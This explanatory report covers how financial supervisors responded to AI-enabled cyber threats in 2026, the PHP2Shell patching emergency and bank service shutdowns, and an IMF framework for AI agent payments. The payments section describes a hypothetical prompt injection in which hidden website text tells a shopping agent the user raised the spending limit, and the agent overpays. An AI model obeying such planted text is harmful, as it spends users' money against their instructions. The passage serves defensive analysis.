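In the short term, Buch wanted banks to patch faster and in larger volumes, improve their monitoring, and check that their suppliers were ready to do the same. They were to start with internet-facing systems. Longer-term measures included improving recovery and replacing technology that its makers no longer support. Banks were to assume that intruders would get past their outer defences, and to divide their networks so that one compromised machine would not give access to the rest. Buch also suggested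 that they rehearse for the loss of a cloud service and for attacks that exploit zero-day flaws.

The letter creates no new legal duties. It relies on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU law on technology risk in finance, which has applied since January 2025. But the ECB can impose measures on a bank it considers badly run, so a chief executive would be unwise to treat the request as optional. A team of ECB and national supervisors discusses the plan with each bank and monitors progress.

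Buch also told banks to deal "without delay" with weaknesses that supervisors had already found in the areas the letter covered. This instruction may have had a more immediate effect than the plans, because the weaknesses are specific to each bank and the ECB already knows about them.

The letter contains no figures on AI-enabled attacks. Its evidence about banks comes from earlier supervision, including a 2024 cyber stress test of 109 banks. The ECB asked them to assume that an attack had damaged the databases of their core systems, and required 28 of them to carry out an actual recovery test. The ECB concluded that banks had recovery plans but needed to improve them. The test is evidence of weaknesses in banks, but it took place before Mythos existed and doesn't show what frontier models can do to them.

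The ECB will also compare all the plans and share its conclusions with the banks, but the letter sets no date for this. The comparison could show whether many banks rely on the same emergency help.

### What the banks had asked for

The ECB discussed frontier AI with large banks on 12 May, at a meeting with their trade association, the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME). Two weeks later, AFME's *Frontier AI* (2026) asked the ECB to delay on-site inspections and tests in which hired experts attack a bank's systems, and to cancel that year's questionnaire on IT risk. The specialists who handle supervisors' demands also patch the banks' systems, so time they spend on an inspection delays the repairs.

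The ECB agreed to some of this. It moved the questionnaire's deadline from September 2026 to February 2027 and said it would consider changes to inspections case by case. Banks could also ask for more time to fix older problems unrelated to the letter's priorities. This relief means the ECB will learn some things about banks' IT later, even though it believes the danger is rising.

AFME also wanted supervisors to tolerate more downtime so that banks could install patches. The request has some merit, because a bank that is never allowed to interrupt a service will leave some flaws unpatched. Buch told banks to review their risk limits, including those affected by more frequent patching, but did not promise to accept longer outages. She wanted banks to fix flaws quickly while keeping services stable.

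AFME's most contentious request was that a bank be allowed to patch a flaw before disclosing anything about it, even to a regulator. It also wanted to reverse the duty to notify customers at the same time as the authorities, which is part of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of software and connected devices. A list of unpatched flaws would help attackers, and frequent public notices could alarm customers whose money was never at risk. But if a bank finds a flaw in a product that 30 others use and tells the regulator only after patching it, the regulator cannot warn the others in time. An early confidential report to the regulator, with publication delayed, would meet most of AFME's concern about public disclosure without creating this problem.

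It would not remove the risk that somebody breaks into the regulator's systems. AFME asked the ECB for assurance about the security of its own systems, and wanted supervisors to collect aggregate information where possible. This is reasonable because the action plans the ECB collects describe how the euro area's largest banks intend to defend themselves.

### The statement by the European Supervisory Authorities

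The ECB's letter went only to large banks. On 31 July the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), the three EU agencies for banking, insurance and securities markets, addressed financial firms in general. The ESAs' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) gives examples of measures to prevent, detect and recover from attacks. The examples add no requirements, and firms can adapt them to their size. National supervisors may set their own expectations.

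The ESAs went further than Buch on automation. They suggested that firms consider automatic patching for high-risk systems and aim to extend it to backup systems, which attackers could otherwise enter through a flaw already fixed elsewhere. However, if a faulty patch reaches the main system and the backup together, the firm has no working backup. The ESAs therefore recommended testing, careful scheduling and a way to reverse each change. A bank could, for instance, patch the backup a day after the main system, though this would leave the backup exposed for that day.

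They also warned that annual penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, might no longer be enough. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, which supports this warning. At that rate, the length would grow nearly sixfold between annual tests.

### How the Federal Reserve's reports changed

The Federal Reserve's twice-yearly financial stability report includes a chapter called *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*. In November 2025, the chapter attributed the link between AI and cyber attacks to "industry experts", who thought AI "could introduce new possibilities". In May 2026, the Federal Reserve stated as its own view that language models and AI agents had become better at finding and exploiting flaws, and that this had created new challenges for financial firms and their suppliers. Cyber attacks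 also moved from third to first among the chapter's three risks. The Federal Reserve gave no measurements of its own to support the change.

Each edition also includes a survey in which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks professionals at banks, brokers, investment funds and advisory firms which shocks would do the most harm over the next 12 to 18 months. According to Insurance Business' *The Fed just doubled its AI risk warning* (2026), the share naming AI rose from 30% in autumn 2025 to 50% in spring 2026, an increase of two-thirds rather than the doubling in its headline. The survey had only 23 respondents in the autumn and 20 in the spring, so the number naming AI rose from about seven to ten.

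Those ten may not have had cyber attacks in mind. The Federal Reserve's summary of the spring answers lists share prices, borrowing to pay for AI investment and the effect on jobs as AI concerns. Respondents treated a successful cyber attack as a separate risk, less often cited than the leading ones but with the most severe potential consequences. More respondents cited geopolitical risks and the oil shock than AI. Reuters' *Geopolitical risks, oil shock cited as top worries* puts those figures at about 75% and 70%.

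In the November 2026 report, the share of respondents naming AI reached 87%, and 43% named cyber attacks specifically, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報's *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*. The article's percentages would all fit a panel of 23, which would mean about 20 people named AI and ten named cyber attacks. *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网* (樊, 2026) reported that this time respondents' reasons for worrying about AI included AI-driven cyber attacks, alongside high share prices and complex financing. Cyber attacks were also among the three risks whose mentions had risen most since the spring.

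The survey is good evidence that opinion had shifted among a small group of financial professionals. It is little help in estimating the probability of an attack, and the respondents had no special knowledge of what models could do. Much of the report dealt with the debt that companies were taking on to build data centres.

### The American approach to supervision

None of these reports requires banks to do anything. The Federal Reserve's supervisory policy is clearer in a speech by Michelle Bowman, its Vice Chair for Supervision, which the Federal Reserve (2026) published on 1 May. Bowman said supervisors had monitored banks' use of AI for nearly a decade and called the technology a "force multiplier" for the financial system. ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman* (2026) reported that she wanted guidance that could adapt as AI changed, and that she thought regulators should help banks adopt AI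 tools safely and efficiently. She said banks were relying on their existing risk management procedures.

The US Treasury's role includes coordinating the main federal financial regulators through the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which the Treasury Secretary chairs. In its December 2025 annual report, published before Mythos, the council called cyber risk a credible threat to the whole financial system, though no incident had yet caused major financial disruption, according to PYMNTS's *Financial Stability Council Trains Its Lens on Cyberattacks and AI* (2025). The council set up a working group to find uses for AI within the agencies and to talk to industry. It also wanted to reduce the burden of bank regulation, which makes a new layer of AI rules for banks less likely.

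American banks still have binding duties. Since 2022, for example, they have had to notify their federal regulator of a serious computer incident within 36 hours. US supervisors differed from the ECB mainly in how they applied existing rules to frontier AI. The ECB asked every large bank for a plan by the same date, which lets it compare them, while Bowman emphasised flexibility. Her approach spares a bank from writing a long document about models that may be out of date by the time a supervisor reads the document, but it also makes it harder to find out which banks have fallen behind.

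### Canada, Singapore and Hong Kong

In a 2024 report, Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), found that the share of financial institutions using AI had risen from about 30% in 2019 to 50% in 2023, and projected that it would reach 70% by 2026. The report also cites a survey by Biocatch, a fraud-detection company, in which 91% of institutions were reconsidering voice verification because AI can clone voices. The danger there is criminals impersonating customers, which is separate from the danger of models that find flaws in software. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) lists OSFI with the FSB among the bodies raising the alarm in August 2026, but the OSFI report it cites is the one from 2024.

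OSFI's Guideline B-13, in effect since January 2024, covers technology and cyber risk, including patching and recovery. OSFI uses it to assess banks and can intervene when they fall short, though it is not a statute. OSFI also expects banks to report serious incidents within 24 hours. Another guideline, on models, takes effect in May 2027 and explicitly covers the AI that banks use themselves.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) sets stricter limits on outages. Its legally binding notices require banks to be able to restore each critical system within four hours and to keep its unscheduled downtime below four hours in any 12 months. A separate notice requires banks to install security patches within a time that reflects the risk of each flaw. A planned shutdown to install a patch does not count toward the annual limit, but an unscheduled outage caused by a faulty patch does.

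In Hong Kong, a law on the computer systems of critical infrastructure took effect on 1 January 2026. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) oversees how designated banks carry out the law's preventive duties. These banks must assess their security risks every year and commission an independent audit at least every two years. The law covers cyber security in general and was not a response to frontier models.

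National cyber agencies addressed the models more directly. Buch's letter refers banks to advice on frontier AI from the Canadian and Singaporean governments, among others. This advice is for organisations in every industry, so it does not cover problems specific to banks, such as completing payments by the end of the day.

| Authority | Document | Legal force | Main demand on banks |
|---|---|---|---|
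| ECB | Letter from Buch, 7 July 2026 | Supervisory request under binding law | Submit an action plan by 31 October 2026 |
| ESAs | Statement, 31 July 2026 | Non-binding | Consider better prevention, detection and recovery |
| Federal Reserve | Stability reports, May and November 2026 | None | None |
| OSFI | Guideline B-13, January 2024 | Guideline backed by supervision | Manage cyber risk |
| MAS | Notices on technology risk and cyber hygiene | Binding | Restore critical systems within four hours |
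| HKMA | Critical infrastructure law, January 2026 | Binding on designated banks | Assess risks yearly |

### Unequal access to the strongest models

Both the ECB and the ESAs encouraged banks to use AI for defence. Buch attached conditions, including a prior risk assessment and human oversight, and the ESAs said firms should "ideally" try to match the speed and sophistication of attackers who use AI. For much of 2026, many European banks could not use the best models for this, because Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government decided who had access. The banks' supervisors had no way of getting them the models.

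Unequal access to strong AI models also makes banks harder to compare. Suppose two banks each have 400 serious flaws in software they wrote themselves. The first uses a strong model to find all 400 and fixes 350. The second finds 40 with older tools and fixes them all. The first bank's records show 50 open flaws and the second bank's show none, although the second still has 360. A supervisor who judged banks by their recorded open flaws would criticise the first bank, even though it is safer. It would help to ask each bank which tools it used and how much of its software it examined.

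The case for restricting access to a model is strongest just after its developer finishes it. The makers of widely used software have not yet fixed the flaws the model can find, and one careless customer could give criminals the means to exploit them. Giving software makers access first also protects banks without access, because those banks receive the patches. A bank with too few staff to fix the flaws it already knows about would gain little from finding more.

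These patches only partly help the banks shut out. They do not cover software a bank wrote itself, or the way it has configured other companies' products. Attackers may also get a comparable model before the bank does. The selection can also be unfair if it depends more on a bank's nationality than on the quality of its security. Lagarde made this kind of complaint in October about vetting by the US administration.

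Restricting access to a model is easier to defend for a short time than for a long one. After Moonshot AI's open-weight model roughly matched Mythos 5 in November, keeping Mythos 5 from a well-run European bank did much less to stop criminals. The case for restricting access still applied to newer closed models. As a compromise, vetted security companies could examine software for banks that lack access, although this would concentrate information about many banks' weaknesses in those companies.

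### Why bank supervisors cannot give orders to AI developers

A bank supervisor's power comes mainly from the licence that a company needs to take deposits. An AI developer needs no such licence to train or release a model, so the ECB cannot tell Anthropic to delay a release or require Moonshot AI to add safeguards. DORA applies to developers only when they supply financial firms.

DORA gives supervisors several indirect ways to influence a supplier, the first of which is through contracts. According to Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans*, DORA requires financial firms to have certain terms in their contracts with technology suppliers. For important services, these include rights to inspect the supplier, help during an incident and a workable way to leave. A bank that rents a frontier model for an important task would have to get these terms from the developer, which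 is easier for a large bank than a small one. If a bank downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, there may be no contract.

The second is direct oversight of the most important suppliers. The ESAs can designate a technology company as critical to EU finance, much as the Treasury can in the UK. Their first list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI. The ESAs can demand information from a designated company, inspect it and make recommendations. If it refuses to supply information or allow an inspection, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months, or about 0.5% of a year's turnover in total. They cannot fine a company for rejecting a recommendation, but it must explain why.

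Banks often use frontier models through these cloud companies, so the ESAs can examine how a cloud company protects a service that includes a model. In 2026 the ESAs asked the designated suppliers how they were dealing with the new capabilities, and planned to include AI threats in their 2027 inspections. These checks could improve the security of the service, but they give the ESAs no say over whether a developer releases the model.

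As a last resort, a supervisor can order banks to suspend or stop using a designated supplier's service. The threat of such an order matters to a cloud company with many financial customers. But using this power to address the dangers of frontier AI could backfire, because banks would lose a defensive tool while criminals kept their own AI tools.

The EU's AI Act requires developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk and to protect the models against theft. The Act uses the term to mean large-scale harm to society, not specifically to finance. The European Commission enforces these duties and can restrict a model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it. Financial supervisors can give the Commission evidence about the danger to banks, but they cannot make that decision themselves.

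American bank regulators have a narrower version of the same power. A 1962 law lets them examine companies that perform certain services for banks, and the Financial Stability Oversight Council supported joint examinations of these suppliers. But the council also asked Congress to give adequate powers over suppliers to the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Some American financial supervisors therefore lacked sufficient authority over their firms' suppliers well before the question of AI developers arose.

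## The patching surge and the PHP flaws of October 2026

Regulators made most of their predictions about frontier AI before there was much evidence to check them against. The first large test came in October 2026, when the makers of PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of the world's websites, rushed out fixes for two critical flaws. By December there was clear evidence for two of the predictions, that AI would uncover many more flaws and that defensive measures would cause disruption of their own. There was some evidence for a third, that firms would have less time to fix flaws. A fourth, that attacks would hit many financial firms at once, had not come true.

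### How the PHP emergency unfolded

Security researchers reported the two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, after auditing PHP with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Without logging in, an attacker could send a web server requests that used up PHP's memory and corrupted some of its data, then exploit the corruption to run programs on the server. According to IT Finanzmagazin's *PHP2Shell-Sicherheitslücken bedrohen weiterhin auch Banken und Finanzdienstleister* (2026), an attack could work before any of the website's own code ran, so even a well-written site could be vulnerable. The flaws affected versions as old as PHP 5.4, released in 2012.

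AI may deserve only part of the credit for the discovery. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reported that PHP's small team of maintainers already knew of the bug. Knowing about a bug doesn't mean knowing that an attacker can use it to take over a server, but the delay came at least partly from slow repair, which better tools for finding flaws would not speed up.

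PHP's developers had planned to publish the patches later but brought the release forward after technical details leaked. Early on 21 October, Japanese time, they announced that two critical flaws existed and told users to prepare. The patches came out at 11 p.m. in Japan, or 14:00 UTC.

Attackers had already started by 17 October, when Amazon's security team saw the first attempt, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Neun Tage Blindflug* (2026). The security company OffSeq runs decoy servers that record what attackers send them. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that these servers received the first apparent attack about 16 hours before the patches were released, and a second type of attack a little over two hours after. By 22 October Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, had seen millions of attempts, according to PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Reports Millions of Exploit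 Attempts After PHP Flaws Disclosed* (2026). Germany's cyber security agency later put the number in the tens of millions.

These figures are a poor measure of how many attacks succeeded, because a program can send the same request to thousands of servers without checking whether they use PHP. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no large-scale exploitation. Ferreira's headline described an exploit that "ravages servers", which fits poorly with that finding.

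In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or an overreaction. The lack of mass break-ins doesn't settle this. Organisations may have prevented them by patching quickly and closing websites, or the flaws may have been hard to exploit, since an attack depended on the PHP version and the server's configuration. Some break-ins may also not have been discovered yet. The best evidence would come from vulnerable servers that stayed online without a patch. If most of them escaped harm, the danger was probably smaller than it seemed in October.

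### Less time to patch

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) had warned that attackers would need hours rather than weeks to exploit a newly disclosed flaw. In the PHP case, the first attempt came four days before the patch, so fast patching could not protect firms during those days.

This supports the prediction that defenders would have less time, but not necessarily the ESRB's explanation for it. The leak gave attackers a head start that they could have used without a frontier model. Whoever attacked OffSeq's decoys two hours after the patches may have prepared the attack from the leaked details rather than by analysing the fix. OffSeq saw only nine source addresses in the first 48 hours, too few to show how attackers in general were working.

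The case also exposed a weakness in how firms decide what to patch first. PHP2Shell scored 9.2 out of 10 on CVSS, a common measure of how severe a flaw is. Another common score, EPSS, estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. PHP2Shell's EPSS score was only about 5% to 12% in the first days, although attacks had begun. It jumped to 99.98% around 26 October, the day the US cyber security agency CISA added the flaws to its list of those that attackers are known to exploit. Amazon had seen the first attempt nine days earlier.

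PHP2Shell's severity score put it at the top of nearly every financial firm's list anyway, so the slow estimate probably did little harm. A slow estimate could do more harm for a medium-severity flaw, which a bank might leave unpatched for weeks because it relied on a low probability that was already out of date.

Many firms lost time earlier still, because they didn't know which of their machines ran PHP. *Neun Tage Blindflug*, an article by executives at two companies that analyse cyber risk, describes a scan on 29 October of the 50 largest banks and 50 largest insurers in the German market. It found more than 12,000 servers that anyone could reach from the internet. Some firms had ten and others more than 2,500. A firm with thousands of servers and an incomplete inventory could spend the first hours of an emergency looking for the software it has to patch.

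The October patch did not end the problem. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* that researchers had revealed another serious bug by 26 October, this time without an emergency fix. A month later, in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, Arghire (2026) described a flaw that attackers could use if PHP was interrupted while overwriting a visitor's stored session data. Firms that had rushed to patch in October therefore had to return to the same software.

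### The banks that suspended services

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) had warned that defensive work could disrupt finance even without an attack. In September, a month before the PHP emergency, 北山 (2026) reported in *銀行システム｢停止前夜｣* that bank staff in Japan had the same worry. They feared that the number of patches could force them to stop systems deliberately at any time.

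In October, 85 of Japan's 95 regional banks suspended some services, according to 髙岡 (2026), in *【PHP騒動】地銀95行中85行が｢一部サービス停止｣*. MUFG Bank, the country's largest, stopped customers from opening investment fund accounts and uploading identity documents. Shizuoka Bank announced that it would temporarily shut down its website and app. 钱 (2026) reported in *PHP重大漏洞致日本多网站暂停服务* that Mizuho Bank carried out emergency maintenance and that two large brokers, Daiwa and Mitsubishi UFJ Morgan Stanley, paused some services.

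Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had encouraged such closures, writing that temporarily closing a website was an effective way to reduce the risk for anyone who could not patch quickly, according to 信濃毎日新聞's *プログラム言語PHPに重大欠陥* (2026). Closing a site for a night was a sensible choice for most banks while an attack method was circulating and they had not yet installed a patch.

The Japanese Bankers Association said it had found no effect from the shutdowns on settlement between banks. Banks usually keep core accounts and payment systems separate from their public websites, so a bank can take down a web page for new customers while transfers continue. The disruption affected many banks, but mostly services that customers could do without for a day or two.

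Other countries' banks reported less trouble. Germany's savings banks association saw no effects on online banking as of 23 October. Two of South Korea's five largest commercial banks, KB Kookmin and Woori, used PHP. Both took measures including patching and reported no problems (구, *PHP 보안 취약점에 해킹 비상*, 2026). The Korean financial authorities told every financial firm to install the patches and tracked their progress in real time (이데일리, *금융권, PHP 취약점 긴급대응 나서*, 2026). Such tracking would give a supervisor the information about patching speed that the UK authorities lacked in November.

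Some of the most serious disruption was outside finance. *PHP脆弱性、海外では“政府サイトごと停止”も* (林, 2026) reports that the Netherlands switched off DigiD, the login its residents use for public services, and that Finland closed all of its government's online public services. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation limited access to their sites. In Japan, the phone company SoftBank stopped sending emergency alerts, including earthquake and tsunami warnings, on the morning of 23 October and expected to restore them on 26 October, according to *ソフトバンク、PHP脆弱性対応で緊急速報メールを停止* (三村, 2026). If an earthquake had struck during those days, the precaution could have done far more harm than the attack it was meant to prevent.

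The FPC correctly predicted that patching would cause disruption, but most of the reported disruption came from organisations deliberately switching services off, rather than from the mistakes and outages it had expected from rushed patches. Deliberate shutdowns are easier to control, because a bank can choose the hour and warn its customers. But they are more likely to hit many banks on the same day, since the banks all respond to the same announcement.

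In October banks had to shut down only systems at the edge of their business. A flaw in software closer to the payment systems would leave a bank with a much harder choice: stay online and risk an intrusion, or shut down and miss the FPC's end-of-day deadline for critical payments. In a September interview with 北山 (2026), the chair of a Japanese public-private working group on AI threats raised the prospect of stopping bank systems to protect customers.

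### More flaws, and more of them under attack

The best-supported prediction is that AI would uncover many more flaws. By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been publicly recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security company VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. In October alone, Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

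VulnCheck also found that attackers exploited about 1.4% of recorded flaws, roughly the same share as before. Because the total had doubled, that means about twice as many exploited flaws. In 2026, 1.4% of 100,000 flaws is about 1,400, or more than four a day, while the same share of the 2025 total, which was below 50,000, would have been fewer than 700, or fewer than two a day.

The share of flaws that attackers exploited held steady as the total number of flaws doubled, which suggests that they kept up, possibly with the help of AI. If they had the time and skill to exploit only a fixed number, the share would have halved. The true share is more likely to be above 1.4% than below it, because VulnCheck can count only detected attacks and attackers have had little time to use flaws recorded in October or November. A single bank is exposed only to flaws in software that it or its suppliers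 use.

Serious flaws had become cheap to find. In November the security company Calif found one in Java, another widely used programming language, after an hour's work with OpenAI's Codex that cost less than $200 in AI use, according to PYMNTS's *Critical Java Vulnerability Raises New Security Concerns for Banks* (2026). The flaw, known as Java4Shell, could let attackers run code without logging in, and CISA urged organisations to patch it immediately. Banks had now been told twice in a month to search their systems for a critical flaw. Java is a greater worry than PHP because many banks use it for internal systems as well as websites.

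Cisco, which makes network equipment, identified 25 products affected by the flaw, and several still had no patch when PYMNTS reported on it. A bank that uses one of the unpatched products can limit access to it or switch it off, but has to wait for Cisco to fix it.

Repairs lagged well behind discovery elsewhere too. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its models, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that the company had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The combined total almost matches Anthropic's figure from early November, but Anthropic put the number of patched flaws at 629. Between 88% and 96% of the reported flaws were still open, depending on which count is right.

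### How soon anyone could download the spring models' abilities

On 16 October the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April, so this delay implies that an open-weight equivalent would appear between 7 October and 7 November.

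The estimate was about right, though slightly too long. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, roughly matched both Mythos Preview and its successor, Mythos 5. Counted from Mythos 5's release on 9 June, Epoch AI's delay would have put an open-weight equivalent between 9 December and 9 January, at least a week after Kimi's release.

The capabilities of spring 2026 were therefore freely available by the end of the year. If the same delay applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, an open-weight equivalent would appear around May or June 2027.

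### No wave of attacks on banks

The most serious prediction was that attackers would disable many financial firms at once. By early December no such attack had come to light, though there were smaller incidents. On 9 October Japan's Financial Services Agency (2026) warned firms that attackers had broken into a series of online services and stolen customer data, including images of driving licences. It told firms to check their defences and those of their suppliers, but did not attribute the intrusions to AI. In South Korea, 이데일리 described the PHP flaws as a second security emergency for finance after a hack that used AI.

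In November, ATMs at 128 Japanese shinkin banks, which are local cooperative lenders, briefly stopped working properly at the same time. Nippon.com's *(Update) Glitch Briefly Disrupts ATMs at 128 Shinkin Banks in Japan* (2026) called it a glitch and not an attack. The failure shows that one fault can affect more than a hundred banks, as the ESRB's argument assumes, though no attacker appears to have exploited this one.

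The absence of a systemic attack is weak evidence that the risk is low, because such attacks would be rare even if the warnings were right. If the chance of one were 20% a year, there would still be an 86% chance of no attack in eight months, roughly the time from April to December. At 2% a year, the chance of no attack over the same period would be 99%.

October was also a fairly easy test, because the PHP details leaked before Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro. When attackers learn of the next flaw in software as common as PHP, they will be able to download a model that strong.

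## The IMF's three-layer analysis of payments by AI agents

An AI agent may misunderstand what its user wanted and pay for the wrong thing, even when no bank has been attacked and every system that handles the payment works correctly. In April 2026 the IMF published *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note on how payments by AI agents might fit into existing payment systems. It describes a shift from "click-to-pay" to "decide-to-pay", in which software chooses when and whom to pay. The views are Davidovic and Tourpe's, not necessarily the IMF's, and the note does not prescribe policy. Its main contribution is to separate the parts of a payment that an AI model can reasonably handle from those that need fixed rules.

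### The three layers

In the intent layer, the agent turns a person's goal into a specific purchase. Davidovic and Tourpe give the example of a user who asks for the latest book on some topic, from any shop, at the best price. The agent decides where and when to search, compares the offers and prepares a request that names a seller, an item and a price, but no money can move at this stage.

In the authorisation layer, fixed rules determine whether the request may go ahead. The user sets some of them, such as a spending limit or a list of permitted sellers. Banks and card networks add others, including fraud checks and screening for people under sanctions. The system also checks which agent is making the request and for whom. If the request passes, it becomes a payment instruction. If it fails, the system rejects it or returns it to the agent to revise.

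In the settlement layer, money moves through card networks, instant payment systems and central banks' systems. These systems carry out each instruction exactly as they receive it, and the result is final.

Payment companies have used AI since the 1980s, when American Express automated part of its credit approval. Later systems scored payments for fraud. In those cases a person started the payment and the AI helped to assess it, whereas an AI agent can start the payment itself.

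Davidovic and Tourpe recommend this division as a design principle and do not claim that all existing systems follow it. They want to keep AI agents out of settlement but acknowledge that agents could do limited work there. In one of their examples, an agent validates a compliance check in the settlement layer.

### Why varying outputs are a problem

A language model produces text by repeatedly choosing the next fragment from a range of likely ones, so the same instruction can lead to different results. Developers can reduce this variation by making the model favour the most likely fragments. Davidovic and Tourpe consider this insufficient for payments because it does not guarantee the same result every time or make the result easy to interpret in law. A shop must be able to rely on a bank's approval, and a court may later have to establish why the money moved.

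If agents made a million purchases a day and interpreted 99.9% of their instructions correctly, they would still make 1,000 wrong purchases a day. A rule that blocks every payment above the user's limit would stop the wrong purchases that exceed it, but not others, such as a ticket for the wrong day at a permitted price. Separating the layers therefore contains only the errors that rules written in advance can catch.

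Errors are also harder to investigate because an agent's outputs vary. When ordinary software fails, an engineer can often run it again with the same input and see the same fault. An agent may carry out the instruction correctly the second time, and the web pages it read may have changed. Firms therefore need to record an agent's actions as they happen.

### A flight that cost too much

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a return flight to Lisbon for at most £300, and the agent pays £480. There are several possible explanations:

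- **Variant A: the agent misread the instruction.** It took £300 as the limit for each leg of the trip and bought two legs at £240 each.
- **Variant B: hidden text redirected the agent.** A travel website contained text, invisible to people, which told agents that the user had raised the limit to £500. The agent followed it and bought an overpriced ticket. This is a prompt injection.
- **Variant C: a thief had taken over the user's account.** The thief logged in as the user, raised the limit to £500 and had the agent buy a ticket in another name.

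In variants A and B, the error began in the intent layer, because the agent requested a purchase that the user had not asked for. In variant C, the agent correctly followed the instructions of whoever was logged in. The authorisation layer failed, because its authentication should have detected that this person was not the user. The settlement layer worked properly in all three variants, moving £480 as instructed.

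The authorisation layer could also have prevented the loss in variants A and B. If the £300 limit existed only in the user's message, only the agent enforced it. If the user's bank had also enforced the limit, it would have refused to pay £480, whatever the agent had concluded from the message or the website. In variant C, this protection would work only if the thief could not change the bank's limit too. A bank could require a fingerprint to raise it.

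The user's bank statement would look much the same in every variant, with £480 paid to a seller of air tickets using valid credentials. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report on an American banking conference in November, described how a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

An investigator could use other records to tell the variants apart. In variant A, comparing the user's original words, "at most £300", with the agent's request for a limit of "£300 per leg" would show the misreading. In variant B the words and the request also differ, so the investigator would need a copy of each page as the agent read it, because the website's owner could delete the hidden text afterwards. In variant C the agent's own records might look normal, and the evidence would be in the login history, such as an unfamiliar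 device shortly before the limit changed.

The same records would help to expose a user who approved the £480, regretted it and blamed the agent. But the company that provides the agent would probably hold most of them, and in variant A that company may be at fault. Banks and users therefore have good reason to want evidence that the provider can't alter. Providing such evidence is one purpose of signed mandates.

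### What agents could do with payments

Davidovic and Tourpe also consider uses other than shopping. An agent could monitor a household's gas tank, find the cheapest supplier and order a refill. In a warehouse, an agent could match a delivery to its bill and start the payment.

Larger sums are at stake when agents work for companies and banks. An agent could choose the cheapest route for a payment abroad, decide when to exchange the currency and follow up if the payment got stuck. Davidovic and Tourpe also cite research by the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, in which generative AI managed a bank's cash during the day without special training. The AI kept money in reserve, sent urgent payments first and weighed the cost of holding cash against the cost of delay.

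Some of the evidence for these benefits comes from businesses with an interest in the technology. Davidovic and Tourpe call the case for faster cross-border payments "convincing", but they mainly cite publications by Convera, a payments company, and Capco, a consultancy. The research on cash management is more independent, though it does not show how an agent would handle a real bank's payments during a crisis.

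### Many agents acting at once

If many people use agents built on the same model, the agents may react to the same news in the same way. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that payments could then bunch together, which would increase the cash banks need during the day and slow settlement.

This might happen with bank deposits. Many savers leave money in accounts that pay little interest because moving it is a chore, but an agent could move it whenever another bank offered more. Suppose 200,000 customers of one bank let their agents move £5,000 each. If the agents all acted within an hour of a rival's announcement, the bank would lose £1 billion in deposits. If the customers moved the same money by hand over 100 days, the bank would lose an average of £10 million a day and have time to raise its own rate or borrow. The Bank of England's FPC raised a similar concern in November, saying that agents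 could speed up movements of deposits and leave less time to respond, even if each agent did what its user intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

Davidovic and Tourpe infer this from experience with automated trading and describe no case in which agents disrupted a payment system.

Fraud could also happen faster. The hidden text in variant B might work on every agent that reads the page, whereas a fraudster who deceives people usually has to persuade each one. If 10,000 agents read it overnight and each overpaid by £180, their users would lose £1.8 million. Banks' fraud systems look for payments that do not fit a person's usual behaviour, and Davidovic and Tourpe think this approach becomes ineffective when software starts the payments. They are probably too pessimistic, because a bank could learn how its customers' agents normally behave,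 and thousands of payments to one little-known travel site would look suspicious even if agents started them.

Refunds can require a lot of cash too. Suppose a faulty update causes 50,000 agents to make the error in variant A, and one bank refunds each customer £480 on the same day. The bank would have to cover £24 million until it recovered the money from the sellers, if it could. A large bank could easily do this, but a small payment company might not be able to.

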